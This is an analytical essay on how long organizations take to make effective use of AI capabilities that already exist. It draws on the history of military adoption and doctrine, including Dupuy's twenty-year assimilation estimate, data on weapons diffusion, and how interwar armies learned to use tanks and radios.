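# How fast organizations learn to use AI capabilities that already exist: evidence from the history of military doctrine

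## What is the delay between a capability existing and its effective use?

Britain's Royal Navy had the first aircraft carrier, HMS *Furious*, in 1917. The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022) recounts how the American and Japanese navies learned from British experience and then used carriers far more effectively in the Second World War.

Much of the American advantage came from a different idea of what a carrier was for. The older idea was a ship whose planes spotted targets for battleships, but field experiments, war games and pressure from naval aviators led officers to treat the carrier as a floating airfield. Delays like this between when a technology works and when somebody uses it well are common, and scholars of military innovation have studied them for decades.

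Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release new models every few months, while most organizations change their working methods much more slowly. Some abilities of existing models therefore go unused for a time, and users can achieve more with AI even when no better model appears. People disagree about whether such gains could be sudden enough to be dangerous. Military history cannot settle that dispute, but it offers many cases in which historians can measure the delay and look for its causes.

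### The stages of uptake

A 1964 study of weapons divided the uptake of a new technology into three stages that are still useful. Invention ends when a workable prototype exists. Adoption happens when an organization takes the technology into service. Assimilation happens when the organization changes its methods to use the technology well. People tend to forget assimilation when they say that an army "has" tanks or a company "has" AI.

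The adoption lag is the time from a technology's first adoption anywhere to its adoption by a given user. The assimilation lag is the time from an organization's own adoption of the technology to its effective use. The Royal Navy was the first to adopt the aircraft carrier, so its adoption lag was zero, but it still had years of learning ahead.

In an armed force, assimilation usually involves doctrine, the force's shared, taught account of how it will fight and with what. Doctrine is needed because thousands of people have to act on the same idea without stopping to discuss it. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) gives the example of early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. The bombs already worked well, but long testing cycles, quarrels between the services and slow changes in doctrine kept them in trials or niche roles for years before American forces used them widely. More money would not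 obviously have solved the last two problems, which concern organizational capital, an organization's capacity to change its structure, training and habits.

Kreps argues that with AI the gap between technical possibility and use in combat has shrunk from years to months. Her examples suggest that this is mostly faster adoption. India, for instance, deployed Akashteer, an AI air-defense system, in 2024 before it had finished writing the system's procedures.

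Economists call a technology general-purpose if, like electricity, it keeps improving, has many uses and needs complementary inventions to deliver its benefits. If AI is one, as many people expect, then part of the delay is the time it takes to create those inventions.

### Abilities that nobody uses yet

A carrier's owner at least knows that planes can take off from it, but nobody, not even the developer, has a full list of what a newly trained AI model can do. We therefore need a few more terms to describe the delay for AI.

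A latent capability is something an existing model can do, given suitable prompting, tools and procedures, that its users do not yet get from it. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, added software or further training. For example, some earlier language models solved many more arithmetic word problems when users asked for the working first than when they asked only for the answer. The capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people do with them. Deployed capability is what organizations achieve with AI in practice at a given date, rather than what the best model could achieve.

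One good demonstration proves that a capability exists, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester asked badly. Demonstrations therefore give a minimum for the overhang but no maximum. Further training makes the evidence harder to interpret, because it can bring out a skill the model already had or, with enough training, teach it a new one, and there is no sharp line between the two. Developers also elicit many capabilities before release by training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The remaining latent capabilities are probably more often in messy work that no program can score.

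### Four parts of the AI delay

Researchers can split the delay for AI into four parts and measure each separately: finding out what a model can do, building a usable tool, getting permission and access, and changing how work is done. Suppose a company trains a model that can find security flaws in software, and a bank wants to use it to protect its own systems.

At first, a model may be able to find software flaws without anybody knowing. Somebody has to think of giving it real source code, ask in a way that works, and let it run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is genuine. The developer's testers may do this before release, or an outsider may discover the ability by chance a year later. The delay in discovery runs from the model's creation to the first convincing demonstration.

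An expert's demonstration is of little use to an ordinary programmer at the bank. They need a tool that fetches the code, divides it into manageable pieces, runs the model on each, discards false alarms and duplicates, and produces a report they can act on. This part of the delay ends when a non-specialist can run the tool and get results close to the expert's.

The bank then needs permission to use the model. A model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and both developers and governments have restricted such models. In mid-2026 OpenAI classed its GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its own risk framework and, at the US government's request, offered them at first only to a small group of trusted partners. MTS Live's *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* reported that the government had approved those partners in advance, and that it had also allowed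 OpenAI's rival Anthropic to reopen access to its Mythos 5 model. A bank outside the partner group would have waited longer for GPT-5.6 than a bank in it. The bank's own lawyers and security staff also have to approve the model, which can add to the delay.

The last part is assimilation in the full sense. The bank now has the tool, which reports 500 plausible flaws where the old methods found ten. Staff must rank them, write fixes, check that the fixes break nothing and get them installed. If the bank keeps the same small team and quarterly update schedule, it will know about many more flaws but be hardly any safer. The measure for this part is a result, such as the typical time from discovering a flaw to installing its fix.

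Write *t*₀ for the date when the model exists, *t*₁ for the first demonstration, *t*₂ for the usable tool, *t*₃ for access and *t*₄ for effective use. The whole delay for one user is then

*t*₄ − *t*₀ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂) + (*t*₄ − *t*₃).

In real cases the dates can fall out of order. If the bank had access before anybody built a good tool, *t*₃ − *t*₂ is negative, which means that a lack of permission did not delay the bank. Some intervals can end for thousands of organizations on the same day, after a demonstration, a new product or a lifted restriction, but each organization has to change its own working methods. A jump in deployed capability is therefore easiest to imagine where many organizations have already changed their methods and are waiting only for a tool or for permission.

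### How "overhang" changed its meaning

"Overhang" had an earlier meaning in AI, which was unused capacity to build bigger models. The 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* used it in this sense when it asked how far companies or governments could scale up GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, if they chose to spend the money.

In November 2022, Jack Clark described a "capabilities overhang" inside existing language models in the newsletter *Import AI 310* (Clark 2022). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, was responding to a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, tasks at which small models fail and larger ones suddenly do much better. People knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, so there were presumably others that nobody had tested for. He concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think". When OpenAI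 announced GPT-4 in March 2023, he applied the idea to the new model in *Import AI 321* (Clark 2023). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that users would discover it together over the coming months and years. He added that the full range of possible misuses was unknown for the same reason.

OpenAI had adopted the term "capability overhang" by January 2026. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published on 18 January, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. Three days later George Osborne (2026) introduced a full report on the subject in *How countries can end the capability overhang*. Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's program for governments. The report, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability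 Overhang* (2026), defines the overhang as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them.

Clark and OpenAI meant different things. Clark was writing about abilities that nobody had found, which belong to the first part of the delay. OpenAI was writing about abilities that its staff and keenest customers already used but most customers did not, and closing that gap is mainly a matter of changing how people work. The version about captured value also depends on prices, because a firm can use a model very well and still lose the gains when they fall.

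OpenAI's headline finding is that a power user of ChatGPT Plus, a plan that costs $20 a month, uses seven times as many "thinking capabilities" as the median user. A power user is one at the 95th percentile, and OpenAI measures thinking capabilities by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working through a problem. Power users use almost three times as many of these tokens per message, so they must also send more than twice as many messages, and a fair part of the gap comes from more frequent use. The average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as many tokens as the typical Plus user, even without counting the programming tools that the company's engineers mostly rely on. Among people who use the paid business version every month, 19% have never tried data analysis and 12% have never tried search.

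These figures show that people use the same product very differently, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the overhang. Reasoning tokens measure effort, and a person who wants a recipe needs little of it. Heavy users of almost any product use several times as much as the median customer, so a ratio of seven does not establish that the median customer is missing something valuable. Comparing users also does not show which valuable uses even the heaviest users have failed to find. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy that does not capture the most the tools can do, but it believes the true gap is larger, partly because the comparison leaves out subscribers to its more expensive plan.

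OpenAI's report also offers governments the company's own programs in education, skills certification, health and cybersecurity as remedies for the gap. Fidji Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, presents closing the gap as the company's product plan for the year. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, repeating the sevenfold figure, but with "intelligence" in place of reasoning tokens and "the average user" in place of the median user. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blamed workers who give AI tasks that are too small or too big, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive had been making a similar case, and The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* treated the idea as the industry's story for the year. A company whose customers make little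 use of its product has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, though that doesn't make the claim false.

The analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, suspects that people talk of a gap to avoid admitting that the product has no clear place in most people's lives. If somebody cannot think of anything to do with a chatbot on an ordinary day, he argues, it has not changed that person's life. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* goes further. It calls slow diffusion an excuse and says the models lacked the abilities that would make them broadly valuable. It argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and that a model with the same skills should fit in faster because it could read all of a company's files in minutes.

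That objection concerned the models of late 2025, and those of late 2026 can do much more. The comparison with immigrants also ignores permission and access. A new employee can sign a contract and take the blame for a mistake, but a model can do neither, so a firm has to invent other arrangements for it. Still, the objection is right that light use of a model is equally consistent with slow users and with a weak model. Giving the same model and task to a skilled user with good tools can distinguish the two. If that user succeeds where ordinary users fail, there is an overhang.

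### Why military delays are hard to compare

Scholars of war have had similar trouble defining "innovation". Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck surveyed dozens of studies for a 2022 article and found little agreement. They settled on changes in how wars are fought that are meant to increase a military community's ability "to generate power". The World illustrates this definition with the aircraft carrier. The definition does not require a new machine. Revolutionary France's mass conscription qualifies because it allowed the state to put many more people into the field.

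Other scholars define innovation differently. Some count only major changes that become fixed in doctrine, organization or equipment. Some require that the change make the force fight better. Scholars also disagree about whether a tactic that soldiers improvise at the front is an innovation or merely an adaptation.

The length of the delay depends on how effective use is defined. For the aircraft carrier, counting from 1917, there is no delay if a new type of ship in service is enough. If effective use requires a settled idea of how to use the ship, the delay ends at some point between the wars. If it requires success in battle, the delay runs into the 1940s, more than twenty years after *Furious*. An average that mixes these definitions means very little. Definitions that count only successful changes also make the typical delay look shorter than it was, because they exclude armies that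 never learned to use a weapon. Similarly, a survey that counts companies "using AI" measures something closer to having a carrier in service in 1917 than to using carrier fleets effectively in 1942.

### Why armed forces are a useful test

Despite these cautions, armed forces are among the better places to study the delay. Rivals often have much the same weapons at the same time. When one of two similarly equipped rivals does much better, a lack of equipment cannot explain the difference, and a lack of motive is unlikely to. Armed forces also keep manuals, budgets, exercise reports and war diaries, which historians can use to date when a weapon arrived and, though with more disagreement, when a good way to use it did.

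Armed forces also go for long periods without a real test of what they have learned, and even a busy force can lack the relevant experience. The US military fought small wars almost constantly for some twenty years, and Carlton Haelig argues in *Contemporary American Military Innovation* that this left its ideas about major war based on theory and assumption. Exercises fill some of the gap, but Kreps warns that they can make a force look readier than it is when they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy. She cites the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that its operators, poorly prepared for such conditions, had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

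Military delays are probably longer than the delays to expect in programming, because a programmer who uses AI finds out within minutes whether the code runs. They should be a better guide to work that is seriously tested only rarely, such as defending a power grid against a major cyberattack.

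## How long have armed forces taken to absorb new weapons?

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel turned military historian, estimated that armed forces took about twenty years after adopting a weapon to use it effectively. His estimate comes from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), the study that separated invention, adoption and assimilation. In 2025 two scholars in Copenhagen published far more thorough data on when states acquired new weapons. They did not try to date when anybody learned to use the weapons well, so we still have to rely on Dupuy's much rougher figure for how long learning took.

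### The 1964 estimate

The US Army ordered the study while it was working out how to fight with nuclear weapons on the battlefield. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017), the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) gathered 58 case studies from 21 authors, and Dupuy, who directed the work, drew general conclusions from them. HERO had only a few months, did not claim the result was definitive, and left out most Russian experience.

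HERO listed 18 major advances in lethality, from the long pike of the Macedonian infantry in about 359 BC to the atomic bomb in 1945. Lethality here means a weapon's inherent capacity to kill or disable, which HERO distinguished from its effectiveness in combat. The tank of 1916 was fairly lethal, but its first users gained little from it. Dupuy relied mostly on the ten advances that date from the 1840s or later, because the records were better.

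HERO's summary puts the time from a workable prototype to adoption at 15 to 20 years. Armies came out of each major war with tight budgets, stores full of old weapons and senior officers who had made their careers with them. The wait could be far longer. Patrick Ferguson, a British major, had a serviceable breech-loading rifle in 1776. It loaded from the rear, so a soldier could reload while lying down, but breech-loaders did not really replace rifles that loaded from the muzzle until 1866. HERO also uses "15 to 20 years" for the time between the end of a major war and the appearance of the next group of new weapons, so the figure is better treated as a rough impression of how slowly armies re-equipped than as a measured average.

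After 1830, armies needed about twenty years, "or one generation", to get from the first experimental use of a weapon to full assimilation. HERO attached three conditions to this figure: knowledgeable and imaginative leaders, good coordination between a country's industry, science and armed forces, and a chance to learn from battle. Before 1830, one or more of these was often missing, and assimilation took longer. HERO also mentions 20 to 30 years of experiment, but only for early handguns and the new artillery of the late nineteenth century.

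Armies took about half a century to absorb the arquebus, the first handgun they bought in quantity. At first, soldiers all fired at once and then stood defenseless while they reloaded. Armies eventually solved this with the countermarch, in which men stood in files ten deep and the front rank fired, then walked to the back to reload while the next rank took its turn. The countermarch required a good deal of drill but no new equipment.

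Dupuy repeated the twenty-year figure in his 1980 book, *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare*. The Dupuy Institute quotes his view that the lag had "remained relatively constant" even though inventions were coming faster. If he was right, faster invention leaves an army with more weapons that it has not yet learned to use.

### Why the twenty years are uncertain

HERO's own history fits the figure poorly. HERO says armies did not completely assimilate the long-range rifle of the 1850s, the machine gun or the high-explosive shell until 1918, when the German army began to fight in small teams that combined several weapons and could act independently. The rifle therefore took more than sixty years and the machine gun about thirty. Several of the cases also end with this same change, so HERO had fewer independent observations than cases on its list.

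The end date depends on a demanding standard of effective use. HERO looked for consistent success in attack, an ability to deal with countermeasures, a sharp fall in the user's own casualties, and a doctrine that coordinated the weapon with others. In an annex for HERO, the historian Theodore Ropp observed that armies made good use of the repeating rifle and the machine gun in defense well before they learned to attack with them. Most people would say that a machine-gun crew holding a trench in 1915 was using its weapon effectively, but success in defense alone did not meet HERO's standard.

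These tests also require a war. HERO gives the example of a French officer commissioned in 1872 at the age of 21, who would have been 63 and almost at the end of his career before he faced a European enemy in 1914. An army might learn to use a weapon in five years of peace but be unable to prove it for another fifteen. The First World War ended 21 years before the Second began, so a weapon that appeared late in the first and succeeded early in the second would show a lag of about a generation, however fast armies learned to use it. The spacing of wars may partly explain the constant lag that impressed Dupuy.

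Finally, HERO chose these eighteen weapons because they had changed warfare. That selection left out failures, which makes the typical delay look too short, and modest improvements that troops mastered in weeks, which makes it look too long. We cannot tell from this sample which effect is larger.

### Dupuy's case for assimilation

Dupuy's broader argument, which does not depend on the exact number of years, was that assimilation had mattered much more than invention or adoption, however great the advance in lethality. His best evidence was that armies had won dramatic victories without new weapons. The Germans surprised their opponents in 1918 and 1940, and HERO points out that every item in the German arsenal was already familiar both times. Dupuy allowed one exception, strategic nuclear weapons, which affected national policy merely by existing, before anybody had a settled doctrine for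 them.

According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, Dupuy's 1980 book named only six tactical systems in more than two thousand years in which weapons and tactics had clearly matched: those of Alexander's Macedonians, the Roman legions, the Mongols, the medieval English, Napoleon's French and the Germans of about 1940. The list is better evidence of how often one side learns first than of how often armies learn at all, because Dupuy counted only systems that won decisively with few casualties. When both sides have mastered a weapon, neither is likely to win that way. HERO had made much the same point in 1964, when it attributed the outcome of such fights to command, supply or chance.

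The advantage of being first may also be short-lived. Shawn Woodford, the historian who wrote the Dupuy Institute's article, thinks Germany's methods of 1940 gave it an advantage for perhaps two years, because its opponents were already well on the way to their own versions. He thinks robotics and AI might support a seventh system, but that opponents are more likely to keep adjusting their tactics to offset new weapons.

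### When states acquired new weapons

Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, recorded the year in which each state first used each of 29 kinds of weapon between 1816 and 2023. Their data are part of Correlates of War, a long-running academic project on wars and states. The weapons fall into seven groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. Hariri and Wingender left out naval weapons because these are irrelevant to landlocked countries. They also left out ballistic missiles because they were originally studying how governments repress their own people, which rarely involves missiles.

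The data come from about 500 sources, including arms makers' trade registers, intelligence reports and old newspapers, and cover 5,320 pairs of a state and a weapon. For 95.5% of these pairs, the data show the exact year of adoption, or that the state adopted the weapon before the study period or had not adopted it by the end. Adoption can be dated much more firmly than "effective use".

Hariri and Wingender count a weapon as adopted once it is in service with the armed forces or another branch of government, such as the police. They exclude prototypes and makers' samples but ignore quantity, so an army with ten tanks counts the same as one with ten thousand. They defend this by arguing that armies like to standardize and replace old equipment quickly once they have decided to. Russia, for example, adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years, enough for all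 its soldiers. The argument is more convincing for rifles than for tanks or jets, which many states can afford only in small numbers. They also deliberately excluded doctrine and organization from their definition of technology, so their data don't show how well anyone used a weapon.

They used the adoption dates to calculate each state's lag behind the first adopter. In 1898 France became the first to adopt artillery with a mechanism that absorbed the recoil, so the crew did not have to push the gun back into place after each shot. Germany followed in 1904, a lag of six years. This measure leaves out the time before the first adoption, such as the decades between Ferguson's rifle of 1776 and the Prussian army's adoption of a breech-loader in the 1840s. HERO's figure of 15 to 20 years covers the earlier stage from prototype to adoption, so the two numbers cannot confirm or contradict each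 other.

The leading states, those of Western Europe plus Russia and the United States, had average lags of five to ten years. None averaged zero, because no country was first to adopt every weapon. Prussia and then Germany led for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States for most of the twentieth. Other countries had average lags of twenty to forty years or more. The longest averages are partly a product of method, because Hariri and Wingender assigned a lag of fifty years when a state had taken longer than that to adopt a weapon or had still not adopted it.

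They also plotted the share of states that had adopted a weapon against time. The curve was roughly S-shaped for all five of their example weapons. A few states adopted early, most followed in a fairly short period, and some came late or not at all. The curve for the breech-loading rifle was especially steep. Only a few of Prussia's allies copied the rifle until Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, but by 1870 only a few states were without it. Tanks, jets and modern artillery spread less completely, and none had reached every state within fifty years. Hariri and Wingender suggest cost as one reason, because a small country can afford rifles but may prefer to rely on allies for the other weapons.

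Like HERO, they selected weapons that had succeeded. They included an improvement to an existing type of weapon only if it had come into widespread use. Their lags therefore describe how fast states bought weapons that turned out to be worth having, though buyers could not have known this at the time.

### What went with faster adoption

To find out which states adopted sooner, Hariri and Wingender ran a regression. This is a calculation that estimates how much a result differs between cases that differ in one respect, while it allows for other differences that the researcher has measured. Each of their cases is a pair of one country and one technology, such as Germany and the recoil-absorbing gun, and they had 1,064 pairs. In simplified form, the equation is

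lag = country effect + technology effect − (*β*₁ × war) − (*β*₂ × neighbor) − … + error.

Each factor is either 1 or 0. "War" is 1 if the country was at war during the first ten years after the technology's first adoption anywhere, and "neighbor" is 1 if a neighboring state adopted the technology in those ten years. If *β*₂ is 3, countries with such a neighbor adopted the technology three years sooner, on average, than otherwise similar countries.

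With the technology effect, the calculation compares countries on the same weapon, so the slow spread of expensive jets does not distort the comparison. The country effect, which Hariri and Wingender added only in the final version, compares each country with itself. With it, the calculation tests whether Spain, for example, was quicker than it usually was to adopt weapons that appeared around the time it was at war. The table gives the estimates in years.

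| Factor | Years sooner, factor taken alone | Years sooner, all five factors together | Years sooner, with country effects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Neighbor adopted within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median material capabilities | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1* |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3* |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3* | −0.2* |

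*This estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. "Material capabilities" combine population, urban population, industrial output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The last column uses 1,038 pairs.

The estimate for war falls by almost half between the first column and the last, so much of the simple association reflects the fact that the kind of country that goes to war tends to adopt weapons early anyway. The remaining effects are uncertain, with standard errors that imply a range of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 years for war and 1.5 to 4.9 years for a neighbor's adoption. The estimates for wealth and power nearly vanish in the last column for a different reason. Countries' rankings on both change slowly, and a country that was always rich can't be compared with itself at a poorer time.

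The ten-year window makes these correlations hard to interpret as causal. A country could adopt a weapon in the second year of the window and go to war in the eighth, and the regression would still count it as a country at war that adopted early. It might have bought the weapon because it was planning the war, or started the war because it had the weapon. Hariri and Wingender's figures make the second possibility plausible. In the 103 wars they studied, states that attacked with more advanced arms than their target won 89% of the time, while those that attacked with less advanced arms won 50%. A government that knows it is better armed has more reason to attack. Neighbors may also adopt at similar times because they share an arms supplier or an ally, without either fearing the other. The regression also leaves out countries that never adopted a weapon, so it can help explain only the timing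 of adoption.

Better-armed attackers won more often, but this does not show that Dupuy was wrong to think hardware alone rarely changed the balance of power. Better-armed states were usually richer and stronger in other ways, and the advantage of superior arms drops from 39 percentage points to 29 after adjusting for material capabilities. Many of these states had probably also owned their weapons long enough to learn how to use them. Nobody has coded doctrine for these wars in the same way, so the data cannot separate the effect of having a weapon from the effect of knowing how to use it.

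### Four technologies by date

Armed forces sometimes adopt new technology quickly. In 1779 Britain's Navy Board ordered copper sheathing for its largest warships. Copper plates on the hull kept off weed and shipworm, so a ship sailed faster and lasted longer. By 1786 the entire Royal Navy had them. That year only 3% of the merchant ships on the register of Lloyd's of London did, and thirty years later only 18% did, according to figures that Hariri and Wingender collected from naval historians. They also found that navies adopted steam engines much faster than merchant fleets did.

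They attribute the difference to who made the decision. One board could order copper for every warship, whereas thousands of shipowners each had to be persuaded. The benefits probably differed too. Britain was at war in 1779, and extra speed could decide a chase or a battle, while a merchant had to earn back the price of the copper from cargo. The navy moved more slowly before the order, which came eighteen years after it coppered a frigate, HMS *Alarm*, as an experiment in 1761.

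The table compares the copper with three slower cases. It measures the delay to effective use both from the first adoption anywhere and from adoption by the force that first used the technology well. The dates of effective use for the machine gun and the tank come from HERO's history. Neither HERO's list nor the 2025 data include the aircraft carrier.

| Technology | Workable prototype | First adoption | Effective use | Years from first adoption anywhere | Years from the effective user's own adoption |
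|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern machine gun | Mid-1880s | Late 1880s, Britain | 1918, Germany | About 30 | Just under 20 |
| Tank | 1915–16 | 1916, Britain | 1939–40, Germany | About 23 | About 5 |
| Aircraft carrier | 1917 | 1917, Britain | 1941–42, Japan and the United States | About 24 | About 20 |
| Copper sheathing | 1761 | 1779, Britain | 1786, Britain | 7 | 7 |

In all three slower cases, the first force to adopt the technology was not the first to use it well. A figure such as "23 years for the tank" counts from British adoption to German success, so strictly it doesn't measure how long either army took to assimilate the tank. Germany had only a few tanks in 1918, and the peace treaty then banned them. It formed its first armored divisions in 1935 and used them to great effect within five years. Those five years understate how long Germany took to learn, because its officers had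 spent much of the time since 1918 studying the First World War, including other countries' experience with tanks. The carrier is a fairer test, because the American and Japanese navies both commissioned their first in 1922 and had about twenty years with their own ships.

For copper, "effective use" means the year in which the whole fleet had it, because a coppered ship sailed and fought in much the same way as an uncoppered one. The dates for tanks and carriers have a different meaning because those weapons required new ideas about how to fight.

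### How much of the delay was learning?

A leading state that is typical in both sets of figures adopts a weapon five to ten years after the pioneer, as Hariri and Wingender found. If it then needs all of Dupuy's twenty years to learn, the total is 25 to 30 years, and learning accounts for two-thirds to four-fifths of it.

That probably gives learning too large a share, because a late adopter can copy earlier users. If the state instead catches up with the best user twenty years after the first adoption anywhere, it has had the weapon for 10 to 15 of those years, and learning accounts for half to three-quarters of the delay. On either assumption, leading states took at least as long to learn to use a weapon as they did to adopt it. Dupuy's twenty-year figure is too rough to support a more precise estimate.

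The shares of the delay spent on buying and learning change if the delay is measured from invention. That adds HERO's 15 to 20 years from prototype to adoption, so even the pioneer spends nearly as long deciding to buy as it does learning. Many poorer and smaller states took more than twenty years to acquire a weapon that the leading powers already had, so buying may well have been the larger part of their delay. Where a technology fits existing methods, as copper did, there is very little to learn, and almost all of the delay comes from deciding to buy and fitting the equipment.

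## How does an organization find out what a new technology is good for?

An armed force usually gives a new weapon an existing job. French doctrine in the 1920s treated the tank as "a sort of armored infantry", and navies first used carrier aircraft to look for enemy battleships. This is reasonable at first, because nobody yet understands any other jobs. But a weapon can do an old job adequately for years before anyone learns that it could do a more useful one.

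A better method can be hard to find even when it needs no new equipment. Armies used the arquebus for generations before they adopted the countermarch, a drill in which ranks took turns firing and reloading. If a man needed a minute to reload, ten ranks could fire a volley every six seconds. No soldier could have discovered this by practicing alone, because the benefit appears only when a whole formation does it. Somebody had to think of the drill, persuade a commander to try it and rehearse it with hundreds of men.

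Learning of this kind depends on feedback, and armed forces get very little of it in peacetime. In *Two Lectures*, on how militaries innovated before the two world wars, Murray (2002) borrows the historian Michael Howard's comparison of a peacetime officer to a surgeon who has to stop operating, spend twenty or thirty years reading books and practicing on rubber dummies, and then return to real patients. Exercises can fill the gap only if they are honest tests. Until shortly before the First World War, the German army's annual maneuvers ended with a great cavalry charge led by the Kaiser.

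### How experience becomes doctrine

In early 1943 I. B. Holley was a sergeant teaching aerial gunnery in the US Army Air Forces when researchers discovered that what he and his fellow instructors taught was wrong. He became a historian and an Air Force reserve general, and spent much of his career studying how this could happen. Holley (2004), in *Technology and Military Doctrine*, argues that most doctrine should come from experience. Units try methods in combat, tests and exercises and report the results. Staff officers then compare many reports, work out what has usually succeeded and write it into a manual, which schools and units teach. The writers should rely on extrapolation only where experience is nearly impossible to get, as with nuclear weapons.

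In a 1978 talk, Holley asked why doctrine falls so far behind the "latent capabilities" of new equipment. An American general had earlier answered, in an encyclopedia, that most armies repress original thinkers. Holley thought this gave reformers little to work with. He preferred the advice of the nineteenth-century naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who also complained of conservative officers but recommended careful study of what each new weapon could and couldn't do. The US Army of the 1970s had many offices responsible for doctrine, but Holley found very little guidance on how they should collect or analyze evidence. If he was right, a force full of open-minded officers could still learn slowly because nobody had arranged for their reports to reach the people who wrote the manuals.

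### Three armies and the tank

Britain, France and Germany had similar tanks between the world wars. *'Chariots of fire'* (Castaldi, Fontana and Nuvolari, 2009) compared the technical features of 262 tank models from five countries and found that the designs overlapped heavily, although the countries held very different views on how to use tanks. Experience in building tanks was no great advantage. Between 1921 and 1930 Britain produced 22 models, France six and Germany one.

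Britain also began with the most ambitious ideas, according to *Toward Combined Arms Warfare* (House, 1984), a US Army study of how infantry, tanks, artillery and other branches learned to fight together. In 1918 Colonel J. F. C. Fuller proposed sending fast tanks straight through the German lines to attack the headquarters behind them. His plan relied on a tank that still had development problems when the war ended.

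The British army ran its first big trial in 1927 and 1928. Its Experimental Mechanized Force combined a battalion of light tanks for scouting, a battalion of medium tanks for the assault, a machine-gun battalion, five batteries of motorized artillery and a company of engineers. This was close to the mixture that later succeeded. But the force mixed wheeled and tracked vehicles, some proven and some experimental, and they could move together only very slowly. Some tank officers concluded that the other branches would always hold tanks back. The army dissolved the force in 1928, partly to save money and partly because conservative officers opposed it. A year later Colonel Charles Broad wrote a new regulation on armored formations. House considers it a great advance, but it reflected the preference for using tanks on their own.

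A second trial, in 1934, combined a tank brigade with a partly mechanized infantry brigade. It failed badly because of personal quarrels, poor training and artificial restrictions that the umpires imposed. As a result, General George Lindsay, one of the few senior officers who wanted a mixed armored division, lost his influence. The army then built its Mobile Division, authorized in 1937, largely from cavalry regiments with light tanks and armored cars. The division was suitable for scouting, but its tanks, infantry and artillery mostly answered to separate commanders.

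Even a successful trial did not always change doctrine. During exercises in 1926, some Royal Air Force (RAF) pilots practiced attacking ground targets to support tanks. The Air Ministry responded by asking the army not to encourage pilots to break RAF doctrine, and Britain did little to develop this kind of support until 1942.

In France, General Jean-Baptiste Estienne proposed in 1920 an armored army of 100,000 men and 4,000 tanks. The official regulations of 1921 instead made infantry the main force, with artillery, tanks and aircraft to help it forward according to a careful plan, so tanks moved at walking pace. In 1934 France did form a light mechanized division much like the German armored division of the same period. But a defensive force was easier to justify to French politicians than an offensive one, and the army gave the new division the cavalry's old work of scouting and screening.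 The army formed its first heavier armored divisions only after the war had begun, and issued the regulation for large armored units in March 1940, a few weeks before the German attack.

French officers also had little freedom to point out problems. In the mid-1930s General Maurice Gamelin, the army's commander, required officers to get the high command's approval before publishing any article or book. Murray quotes one officer who recalled that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940". The French war college studied the battles of 1918 closely, but only those that supported its existing methods.

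Germany had almost no tanks, because the peace treaty of 1919 banned them, but it had a strong reason to find out why it had lost the war. General Hans von Seeckt, who rebuilt the army afterward, set up 57 committees to study the fighting. He asked them what new situations had arisen, how well prewar ideas had worked in them, what rules the new weapons required and which problems remained unsolved. In 1922 the army tried out motorized troops in the Harz mountains. Seeckt sent the report to all staffs for study, with a note that much about the tactical use of motor vehicles was still unclear.

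For years German officers practiced with cars covered in plywood, tested some equipment secretly in the Soviet Union, and read British regulations to learn about machines they did not have. By 1929 Heinz Guderian, a staff officer working on motor transport, had decided that tanks alone were useless and needed infantry, artillery, engineers and antitank guns that could keep up with them. In 1931 he took command of a transport battalion and turned it into a miniature version of this force, with one company each of motorcycles, armored cars, dummy tanks and dummy antitank guns. Germany held maneuvers for a full armored, or panzer, division in 1934 and formed three such divisions in 1935.

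Germany's first tanks were poor. The Mark I carried only machine guns, and the Mark II had a small cannon and little armor. House argues that they were valuable because they arrived early, in large numbers and with radios, so crews and commanders could practice and correct their mistakes. Training with plywood dummy tanks may also have helped, because it let the Germans concentrate on how the branches should cooperate. British officers in 1927 had been distracted by vehicles that could not keep pace with one another. But crews could not learn to repair tanks by training with dummies, and breakdowns had almost immobilized Germany's armored force by the end of the 1939 invasion of Poland.

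### Radios and command

Britain was ahead in radio as well. Until about 1930, a tank crew had to tune its radio by hand, and the tank's motion easily knocked the radio off frequency. Colonel Broad started the work that produced radios with preset frequencies between 1930 and 1932, but they were complicated and expensive, and the army was very slow to put them in individual tanks.

Guderian had served with radio units in 1914 and insisted on a radio in every armored vehicle. French units often had radios only in the commanders' tanks and directed the rest with flags or hand signals. The French regulations of 1936 allowed radio only when no other means was available, because the enemy might be listening. Interception was a real danger, but the rule left commanders working as slowly as they had in the previous war.

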